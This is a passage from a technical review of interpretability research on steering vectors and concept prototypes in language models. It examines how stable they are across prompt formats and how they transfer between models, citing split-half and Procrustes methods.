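Llama-2-7B-Chat dates from 2023, and Tan and colleagues, like Braun, tested steering only on multiple-choice answers. Newer experiments show much more stability, but most change the prompts less.

Scherbakov and colleagues fed the same stories to Qwen3-8B in five formats: on their own, as a user's message, as the assistant's reply, and in two formats that also named both concepts. Between formats, the vectors had mean cosines of about 0.92 to 0.97. The researchers averaged only over the story's tokens, so only the text around the story changed. Because the stories were the same, the vectors also share much of their noise, which raises the cosines. The result supports averaging over the text itself when the surrounding format may vary, but it does not show what happens when the concept appears in a different kind of text.

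In a second test, the researchers left out one language, one genre or all stories by one of the two writing models, built vectors from the remaining stories, and tested them on the stories left out. Median AUROC was at least 0.993 in every case. Detection therefore carried over almost perfectly within this collection, but this alone does not show that the vectors' direction stayed the same.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* reports more mixed results for vectors built from prompts with different cues. In Gemma-3 12B, the vector for one cue did not align with those for the other three. The paper also compares vectors built from synthetic texts for each cue, using a common layer near the middle of each model. Their mean cosines were 0.88, 0.71 and 0.88 in models of 4, 9 and 12 billion parameters. These vectors agree much better than most of Braun's,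 although a cosine of 0.71 is still an angle of about 45 degrees.

### Heads that affect answers and heads that ignore format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, approach the problem by choosing which parts of the model to read. They used seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and cause and effect. Each appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They ran 50 prompts for each combination, 1,050 in total, on two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models. For every prompt they built two vectors, each from a small set of attention heads read at the last token.

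The first is a function vector, which uses the heads that most affect the answer. To find them, the researchers spoiled the examples in a prompt, so that "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" became "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →". They replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measured the effect:

effect of a head = P(correct answer, with the replacement) − P(correct answer, without it)

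After averaging this effect over prompts, relations and formats, they took the highest-scoring heads and added up their outputs.

The second vector uses heads whose output depends on the relation and varies little with the format. For each head, the researchers calculated the cosine between its outputs for every pair of prompts, about 550,000 pairs. They then labeled each pair 1 if both prompts show the same relation and 0 otherwise. A head's score is the rank correlation between its cosines and these labels. The score is high if prompts for the same relation, such as antonyms, produce similar outputs in every format and prompts for different relations produce different outputs. An invariant concept vector is the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs.

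The two methods' top five heads did not overlap in any of the four models, and their top 100 had between 6 and 39 in common. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of format had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90, but those for the same relation in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal to each other. Invariant vectors grouped mainly by relation, but format still had some influence, as their mean cosine similarity within a type of format was 0.55.

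To make steering vectors, the researchers averaged each head's output over the 50 prompts for one relation and format, then added the averages together. They tested the vectors on prompts that mix two tasks. One prompt gives Llama 3.1 70B examples of antonyms and of English-to-French translation, followed by the word "salty". Without steering, the model gives a 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the tokens that each antonym vector made more likely, with the increases in percentage points.

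| Format used to build the vector | Function vector | Invariant concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin the French words "sucré" and "doux", which are opposites of "salty". The function vector from French prompts therefore included both the relation and the language. The one from multiple-choice prompts mostly reproduced the layout of the answers. Invariant vectors had a smaller effect when the formats matched, but they favoured the right word in all three cases. This example covers only one prompt, and the researchers had tuned the strength and the number of heads on antonyms. But in all four models, changing the format altered the effect of invariant vectors less than that of function vectors.

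Invariant vectors can strengthen a task that is already present in the prompt, but they can't start one. Adding an invariant vector to a prompt with no examples of the relation had almost no effect. Function vectors are the better choice for strong control in a known format, while invariant vectors are better when a researcher needs similar results across formats.

### Does a concept have a format-free vector?

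These results could mean that a model has no vector for a concept that is independent of the prompt format, and represents "antonym in a multiple-choice question" separately from "antonym in an open question". They could also mean that such a vector exists but common methods for building prototypes mix it with information about the format.

The low cosines between function vectors may not support the first reading, because the vectors are uncentred. Suppose every function vector is the sum of a format part m and a perpendicular relation part g, with m three times as long as g. Two unrelated relations in the same format would have a cosine of 9/10 = 0.90, while the same relation in two unrelated formats would have a cosine of 1/10 = 0.10. Such vectors would produce the reported pattern even if g were identical in every format. Subtracting the average over all relations in a format would remove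 m and show whether the remaining parts match across formats.

Other results suggest that function vectors contain some information that transfers across formats. Opiełka and colleagues took head outputs from multiple-choice prompts and inserted them into corrupted open-ended English prompts. The most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. When they transferred outputs from open-ended to multiple-choice prompts, the largest gain was only 0.02, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer also requires matching the word to its letter.

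The invariant vectors are more direct evidence for the second reading. The researchers also built antonym vectors from English prompts and applied them to Spanish ones, which raised the probability of Spanish antonyms, such as "muerto" for "vivo". The vectors therefore supplied the antonym relation, and the model took the language from the prompt.

This success may not extend to all concepts. In the earlier study *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson found that invariant vectors for the same verbal relation had a mean similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. They found no invariant vector for the more abstract relations "previous" and "next", where prompts about weekdays or the alphabet grouped separately from prompts about the position of items in a row.

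Some concepts might also keep a consistent pattern of similarities between their vectors without sharing a direction. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, built difference-in-means vectors for 18 water words, such as "icy water" and "boiling water", and for temperatures in degrees. In Gemma-2-2B, corresponding steps, such as icy to boiling water and 1°C to 100°C, pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a mean cosine of 0.07. Yet steps that were similar among the water words tended to be similar among the temperatures too, with a rank correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.31 when the researchers shuffled the labels. "Warmer" may therefore have no single vector that works for both subjects. However, noise probably lowers these cosines, because each step is the difference between two estimated vectors. The temperature vectors also steered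 weakly, scoring 0.19 to 0.50 on a scale up to 2.

For simple verbal relations such as antonyms, the evidence favours the second reading, because choosing different heads gives a vector that works across formats. For abstract relations and the behaviours that Braun tested, the question is still open. Centring alone does not always solve the problem, because Braun's vectors were already differences in means and still changed with the prompt type.

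### Checks for a new prototype

The cheapest check is to split the examples into two halves, build a vector from each, and calculate their cosine s. As in a validation split, all texts on one topic should go into the same half. The cosine between the vector from all the examples and the true vector for that template is then about

√(2s / (1 + s))

Suppose we split the examples randomly into two halves, and the prototypes built from each half have a cosine of s. The prototype built from all n examples then has an estimated cosine of √(2s / (1 + s)) with the true vector, which is 0.94 if s is 0.8. We can also use s to estimate R, the total variance of the examples divided by the squared length of the true vector, as (n/2) × (1/s − 1). A prototype needs about R × C² / (1 − C²) examples to reach a cosine of C with the true vector. If R is 9, that is 83 examples for a cosine of 0.95 and 443 for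 0.99.

To test the template, the researcher builds one vector from the first half in template A and another from the second half in template B. Using different texts keeps shared noise from raising the cosine. If s(A) and s(B) are the split-half cosines within each template, the agreement without noise is about

cos(A, B) / √(s(A) × s(B))

For example, a measured cosine of 0.45 with split-half values of 0.9 and 0.8 becomes 0.53 after correcting for noise, so most of the disagreement comes from the templates. Five paraphrases of one instruction are a weak test of stability, so the templates should differ in the ways that matter for the intended use, such as question format, language, speaker, or whether the prompt names the concept.

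Researchers should test prototypes in use as well as compare their cosines, because two vectors with a low cosine can have similar average effects yet work on different questions. They should build the prototype in one template, apply it in another, and report both the average effect and the share of examples that move the wrong way. For multiple-choice questions, separate results for each answer label show whether success depends on the label.

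The tokens that the vector makes more likely can also show whether it includes the prompt format. An opening bracket or a word in the wrong language is a sign that it does. Removing from the vector the main directions in which activations vary across neutral texts will correct this only if those texts also vary in format.

If different templates produce different vectors, the researcher can scale each vector to length one, average them, and test the result on a template left out of the average. If the average works no better on that template than a vector from a single template, it is safer to keep a separate vector for each format and use it only in that format.

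## How far prototypes carry over from one model to another

Fear prototypes from two different models cannot be compared entry by entry. The vectors may have different lengths, and even models of equal width have no common axes. Suppose an engineer rotates every activation at one layer of a model and adjusts the later weights to undo the rotation. The model's output stays the same, but every prototype at that layer now has different entries. Separately trained models can differ in the same way, so a cosine near zero between their fear prototypes is not evidence that they represent fear differently.

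The angles between prototypes in one model are less arbitrary. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, prove that, given the usual normalisation steps, little more than a rotation and a change of overall scale can be applied to the activations without changing the output. Stretching them along one axis, for example, would change it. Rotation and overall scaling preserve angles, so if fear lies close to panic in a model, that closeness does not depend on the model's choice of axes.

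A claim that prototypes are stable across models can therefore mean three things:

- **The recipe carries over.** The same procedure, run from scratch in a second model, gives a vector that detects or steers the concept there.
- **The pattern of similarities carries over.** Concepts with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other.
- **The vector itself carries over.** A map between the two models turns a vector from one into a vector that works in the other.

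### Repeating the emotion study on open models

In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) repeated part of Anthropic's emotion study on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, again with 171 emotions and 205,200 stories. Emotion detection mostly carried over. Hong wrote 12 short messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as news that a dog has died. The intended emotion's vector scored highest of 12 for nine of the messages, and its average rank was 1.33, compared with 6.5 by chance. When only a number in a prompt changed, such as a dose of Tylenol, 19 of 24 trends went in the expected direction. Readings of the "content" vector correlated with Llama's preferences among activities at 0.70, close to the 0.71 that Sofroniew and colleagues found for "blissful" in Claude.

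The steering result did not carry over from Claude to Llama. Adding vectors associated with liking an activity raised Claude's rating of it but slightly lowered Llama's. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between prediction and effect in Llama was −0.96. The effects in Llama were tiny, however, with "content" lowering ratings by 4.6 points, whereas "blissful" raised Claude's by 212. Llama's ratings cover a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, which explains only a small part of that gap.

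Hong attributes the reversal to Llama rejecting unsafe activities more strongly under positive emotions. The steering may also have had little effect on the answer, because Hong added each vector at only one layer, two-thirds of the way up, and only at the tokens naming the activity. Haim and McNamee found that, in models of about this size, changing a concept at its own token has no effect on the answer beyond roughly that depth. Steering at earlier layers would test this explanation.

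The study also has flaws that weaken its evidence. It plots "cosine similarities" between −1.5 and 2.0, outside the possible range of −1 to 1, so these values are probably projections. It counts nine of eleven criteria as passed but names only one failure. The reversed steering correlation counts as a pass because that criterion ignores the sign. Two other criteria failed until Hong corrected errors in the code. The corrections look reasonable, but Hong would have been less likely to notice an error that produced a pass.

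Other replications also only partly support the method. Many of Hollowell's vectors in Gemma 2 27B peaked on tokens with no conceptual content, and the results of van der Ben and colleagues depended on which model had written the stories. Many replications change both the model and the stories, so it is impossible to tell which change caused a difference in results.

Even with identical texts, the same recipe can work much better in one model than in another. Sadeghi and Becker tested three models, and detection was weakest in Gemma. Difference-in-means vectors detected truthfulness and sentiment there at rates not far above chance, although the same vectors steered the model well. A recipe that works in one model therefore needs testing again in the next, separately for detection and for steering.

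### Comparing patterns of similarity

Comparing patterns of similarity requires no map between models. For each model, Murphy and Brostow made a table of the cosines between every pair of words in a list. They scored how well two models' tables agreed, using the same kind of corrected alignment score as Wang, Isola and Cheung. The score averages 0 for unrelated tables and is 1 for proportional ones.

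Most of their vectors are not averages of activations. They start from the matrix J(ℓ) of Anthropic's workspace study, which describes how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer. If u is the output vector with which the model scores a word, the direction at layer ℓ that most promotes the word, now or later, is

v = J(ℓ)ᵀu

For comparison, they also built prototypes in the usual sense by averaging last-token activations over text snippets ending in each word and centring the results.

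The comparison covered 1,456 words and 207 pairs of language models from different families. In late layers, the output directions scored 0.78. The averaged activations scored 0.76, which rose to 0.88 when the researchers limited extreme values. Shuffling the words in one table reduced the score for output directions to 0.002. Agreement rose with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

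These scores are good evidence that language models arrange common words similarly. They are weaker evidence about prototypes for fear or honesty, which researchers build from whole stories or replies. A high score can also come mostly from similar broad groupings, such as animals, tools and foods, even when the models arrange the words within each group differently.

### Fitting a rotation

If two models' vectors have the same pattern of similarities, up to overall scale, a rotation can turn one set into the other. The Procrustes map is the rotation that comes closest to doing this on a set of shared examples. To fit it, a researcher runs both models on the same texts, centres the activations, and puts one model's vectors in the rows of a matrix X and the other's in the matching rows of Y. For models of equal width, the map is the R that minimises

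‖XR − Y‖², subject to RᵀR = I

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A rotation preserves lengths, so when the square is expanded only one term depends on R. Minimising the distance is then the same as maximising the sum of the diagonal entries of RᵀXᵀY. The singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as USVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and S stretches along the axes. The best map keeps the rotations and drops the stretch:

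R = UVᵀ

"Rotation" here includes mirror reflections. When the two models' widths differ, the same formula gives a map that preserves lengths and angles among the directions it matches and discards any others.

In a small example without centring, two texts have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model and (0, 2) and (−2, 0) in the second. Then XᵀY has the rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0). Removing the stretch by 2 leaves the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is a quarter turn. This turns the first model's prototype (3, 1) into (−1, 3). The two vectors are at right angles, although they represent the same concept.

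A close fit on the shared examples is weak evidence that prototypes carry over, because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers, enough to line up many examples by chance. When Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation to correctly matched words, the similarity afterwards was 0.77, but it was still 0.40 when they matched the words at random. A fair test has to use concepts that were not used in the fitting.

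### Steering vectors and detectors need different rules

A map that is not a pure rotation affects steering vectors and detectors differently. Suppose the second model's activations are A times the first model's, so that h′ = Ah. Adding v to h in the first model then corresponds to adding Av to Ah in the second, so the steering vector becomes Av.

A detector w has to give the same score in both models. Since h = A⁻¹h′,

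w·h = w·(A⁻¹h′) = ((A⁻¹)ᵀw)·h′

and the detector becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A applied to w.

Suppose the matrix A, which maps the first model's activations to the second's, doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. A steering vector is multiplied by A, and a detector by the inverse transpose of A. The vector (1, 1) therefore becomes (2, 0.5) for steering and (0.5, 2) for detection, and the cosine between these is 0.47. In the first model, the detector (1, 1) gives the activation (1, 2) a score of 3. That activation becomes (2, 1) in the second model, where the detector (0.5, 2) also gives 3, but the steering vector (2, 0.5) would give 4.5. If A is a rotation, it equals its own inverse transpose, so the two rules agree. Researchers use prototypes for both detection and steering, so they need to choose the rule that fits the use.

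Sadeghi and Becker tested both rules on their Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Maps between models of different widths have no inverse, so they fitted two maps for each pair, one in each direction, by regression on 12,800 Wikipedia texts. They applied the forward map to steering vectors and the transpose of the reverse map to detectors. This transpose contains the inverse covariance of the receiving model's activations, much as the Fisher discriminant does, so it also adjusts the detector to the noise in that model.

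The table compares how well the translated vectors worked for truthfulness and sentiment with how well the receiving model's own vectors worked. The detectors are regularised discriminants, and the steering vectors are differences in means. A value of 1 means the translated vector worked as well as the model's own, and 0 means it was no better than chance for detection or had no effect for steering.

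| Receiving model | Detection, detector rule | Detection, steering rule | Steering, steering rule | Steering, detector rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.74 to 0.86 | 0.54 to 0.70 | −0.13 to 0.45 |
| Qwen | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.62 to 0.87 | 0.64 to 0.93 | −0.03 to 0.85 |
| Gemma | 0.86 to 0.91 | −0.10 to 0.17 | 0.44 to 0.72 | 0.21 to 0.32 |

The right rule did better in every comparison. The wrong rule hurt performance most when Gemma was one of the models, because Gemma's difference in means lies mostly along directions unrelated to the concept. A difference in means translated with the steering rule detected the concept about as well as the receiving model's own difference in means. One translated with the detector rule detected it about as well as it had in the original model.

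Detectors seem to transfer better than steering vectors, but the comparison is uncertain. Detectors had the higher value in 11 of the 12 combinations of model pair and concept when scored by AUROC, which has a ceiling, so a detector can lose much of its separation and still score well. On a scale without a ceiling, detectors kept only 65% to 79% of their separation and had the higher value in 9 of the 12 combinations. By the criteria the researchers fixed in advance, 9 of the 12 results were inconclusive. The maps accounted for 48% to 70% of the variance in new Wikipedia texts but only 13% to 47% in the texts about the concepts, so a better map might improve steering.

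As a control, the researchers also translated detectors with a Procrustes map. This map did about as well as the detector rule in 10 of 12 cases and clearly worse for sentiment detectors translated into Gemma. They did not use it for steering, so these experiments do not show how much steering a pure rotation would preserve.

Translated vectors can also steer a model without resembling its native ones. The sentiment vectors translated from Llama and Qwen had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, yet they steered Gemma 72% and 70% as strongly as that vector did.

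### From close relatives to different families

Models fine-tuned from the same base may need no map between their activation spaces, because fine-tuning starts from the same weights and may leave the axes largely in place. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* tests this by moving vectors unchanged between base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of a model. These vectors, one per layer, were trained with reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning, so they are not averages of activations.

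Thirteen of the 14 transfers helped, but the benefit varied widely, with a median of about a third of the gain that the receiving model got from its own vectors. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of that gain, while vectors from the instruction-tuned version gave the base version only 38%. In the 7B family, vectors from the mathematical version made the instruction-tuned version worse, at −34%. A vector may therefore not work unchanged in another model, even when the two models have a common origin. It is not known whether prototypes would transfer better, since the training could have fitted these vectors to details of a particular version.

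Carrying a prototype over to an unrelated model requires a map between the two models' representations. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) translated concepts from Gemma 2 2B into several other models. They used a sparse autoencoder to describe each text in Gemma by about 16,000 labeled features, then fitted a Procrustes map between these features and the other model's activations on 500,000 sentences.

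To compare translated vectors with native ones, they had GPT-4o mini write 136 to 171 short texts for each of ten concepts, including gardening, video games, and dogs and cats. Each vector was the average activation at the last token for one concept minus the average for the other nine. They built vectors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in the Gemma feature space, translated the Gemma ones, and steered Llama with each kind. The table shows how much steering raised the share of continuations that expressed the concept, where 0 means no increase and 100 means every continuation expressed it.

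| Llama layer | Native vector | Translated vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 | 2.9 |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 2.6 |

On average, the translated vectors scored 5.6 points lower than the native ones and kept about 85% of their effect. The loss was largest at layer 19, where the native vectors worked best. Part of the loss may come from Puri and colleagues fitting the map to the highest value of each coordinate across a sentence but building the vectors from last tokens.

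The test is easy in some respects, because the concepts are mostly topics with their own vocabulary, and GPT-4o mini both wrote the texts and judged the results. Translation also saves little work for a single concept. The native vectors needed fewer than 200 texts each, while the map needed tens of thousands of sentences to work well. In a test of finding the right feature in Llama, the map scored 0.36 out of 1 with 1,000 sentences, 0.94 with 50,000 and 0.97 with all 500,000. Translation is worthwhile when a researcher wants to reuse thousands of labelled concepts.

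Murphy and Brostow tested held-out words more strictly. They used 6,000 words to fit a rotation between language models of different families, then translated the output directions of 300 words that shared no stem with those 6,000. They checked whether each translated vector promoted its own word and measured its effect on 2,499 others. A vector that promotes "dog", for example, should also favour "puppy" over "carburetor". These side effects correlated with those of the receiving model's own vector at 0.78 in middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. A rotation fitted to shuffled pairs gave no positive correlation.

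An unrestricted linear map did somewhat better than a rotation, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.78. Most of the difference came from unequal scales along different axes. When the researchers evened out the variances in each model before rotating, the correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.77. A rotation between averaged activations also worked, with a correlation of 0.81, so the result extends to word prototypes.

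### Shared concepts or shared data?

According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, large models converge on similar representations because their training data all reflect the same world. A more modest explanation is that developers train language models on much the same web text, and that a flexible map between models makes the remaining differences look small. Both explanations predict that translated vectors will work, so researchers need controls to tell them apart.

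A flexible map between two models could match their prototypes even if the prototypes were unrelated. Held-out concepts and shuffled pairs test for this, and the results of Murphy and Brostow pass both tests. The agreement between similarity tables is further evidence, since it involves no fitting. Puri and colleagues also found that random vectors had almost no effect, which rules out the possibility that any strong change to the activations would work.

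It is harder to rule out the influence of shared text. Murphy and Brostow removed from their tables whatever they could predict from how often words occur together and from GloVe, an older set of word vectors built from such counts. Agreement fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. But simple word statistics can account for much of the result in some tasks. The researchers rotated differences such as "elephant" minus "dog" from language models into Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about images, while it processed a photo of a dog. The model then named the new object 87% of the time. With GloVe vectors it did so 51% of the time, compared with 74% for the language models' vectors when the rotation was limited to the same number of dimensions.

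Qwen3-VL was also trained on text, so the researchers tested 19 image classifiers trained without any. They fitted rotations on some class names and tested them on 120 others. A translated vector from a language model raised the intended class's score by 3.10, compared with 0.06 for shuffled pairs. Overlapping training text cannot explain this transfer, so it is the best evidence here for convergence. However, the transfer is much weaker than between language models. The classifier's own vector raised the score by 13.5, more than four times as much, and about two-thirds of the translated vector's effect also applied to closely related classes. The translated vectors therefore conveyed a broad category, such as a kind of animal, better than the exact class.

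Some of the common structure may come from human labels, because the classifiers learned categories that people had chosen and named. Vision models trained without labels showed no such agreement in their output directions, even after the researchers added a simple classifier on top, though their activations did align with those of language models. The results for visible objects are also weak evidence that models converge on abstract concepts, since photographs can reveal that dogs resemble wolves but reveal little about how honesty relates to loyalty.

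Comparisons of prototypes between models also need to control for accidental themes in the source texts. If researchers build both models' fear prototypes from the same stories, any such theme enters both vectors and makes them more similar. Using stories by different writers for each model would remove this source of similarity, as using different texts does in comparisons between templates.

To separate convergence from the effect of shared training data, researchers could train some models on the same collection of text and others on collections with no documents in common. They would build prototypes in each model, compare the patterns of similarity among them, and test whether a mapping between models fitted on some concepts also translates the rest. If the models trained on separate data agreed almost as well as those trained on shared data, overlapping documents could not be the main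 cause of the agreement.
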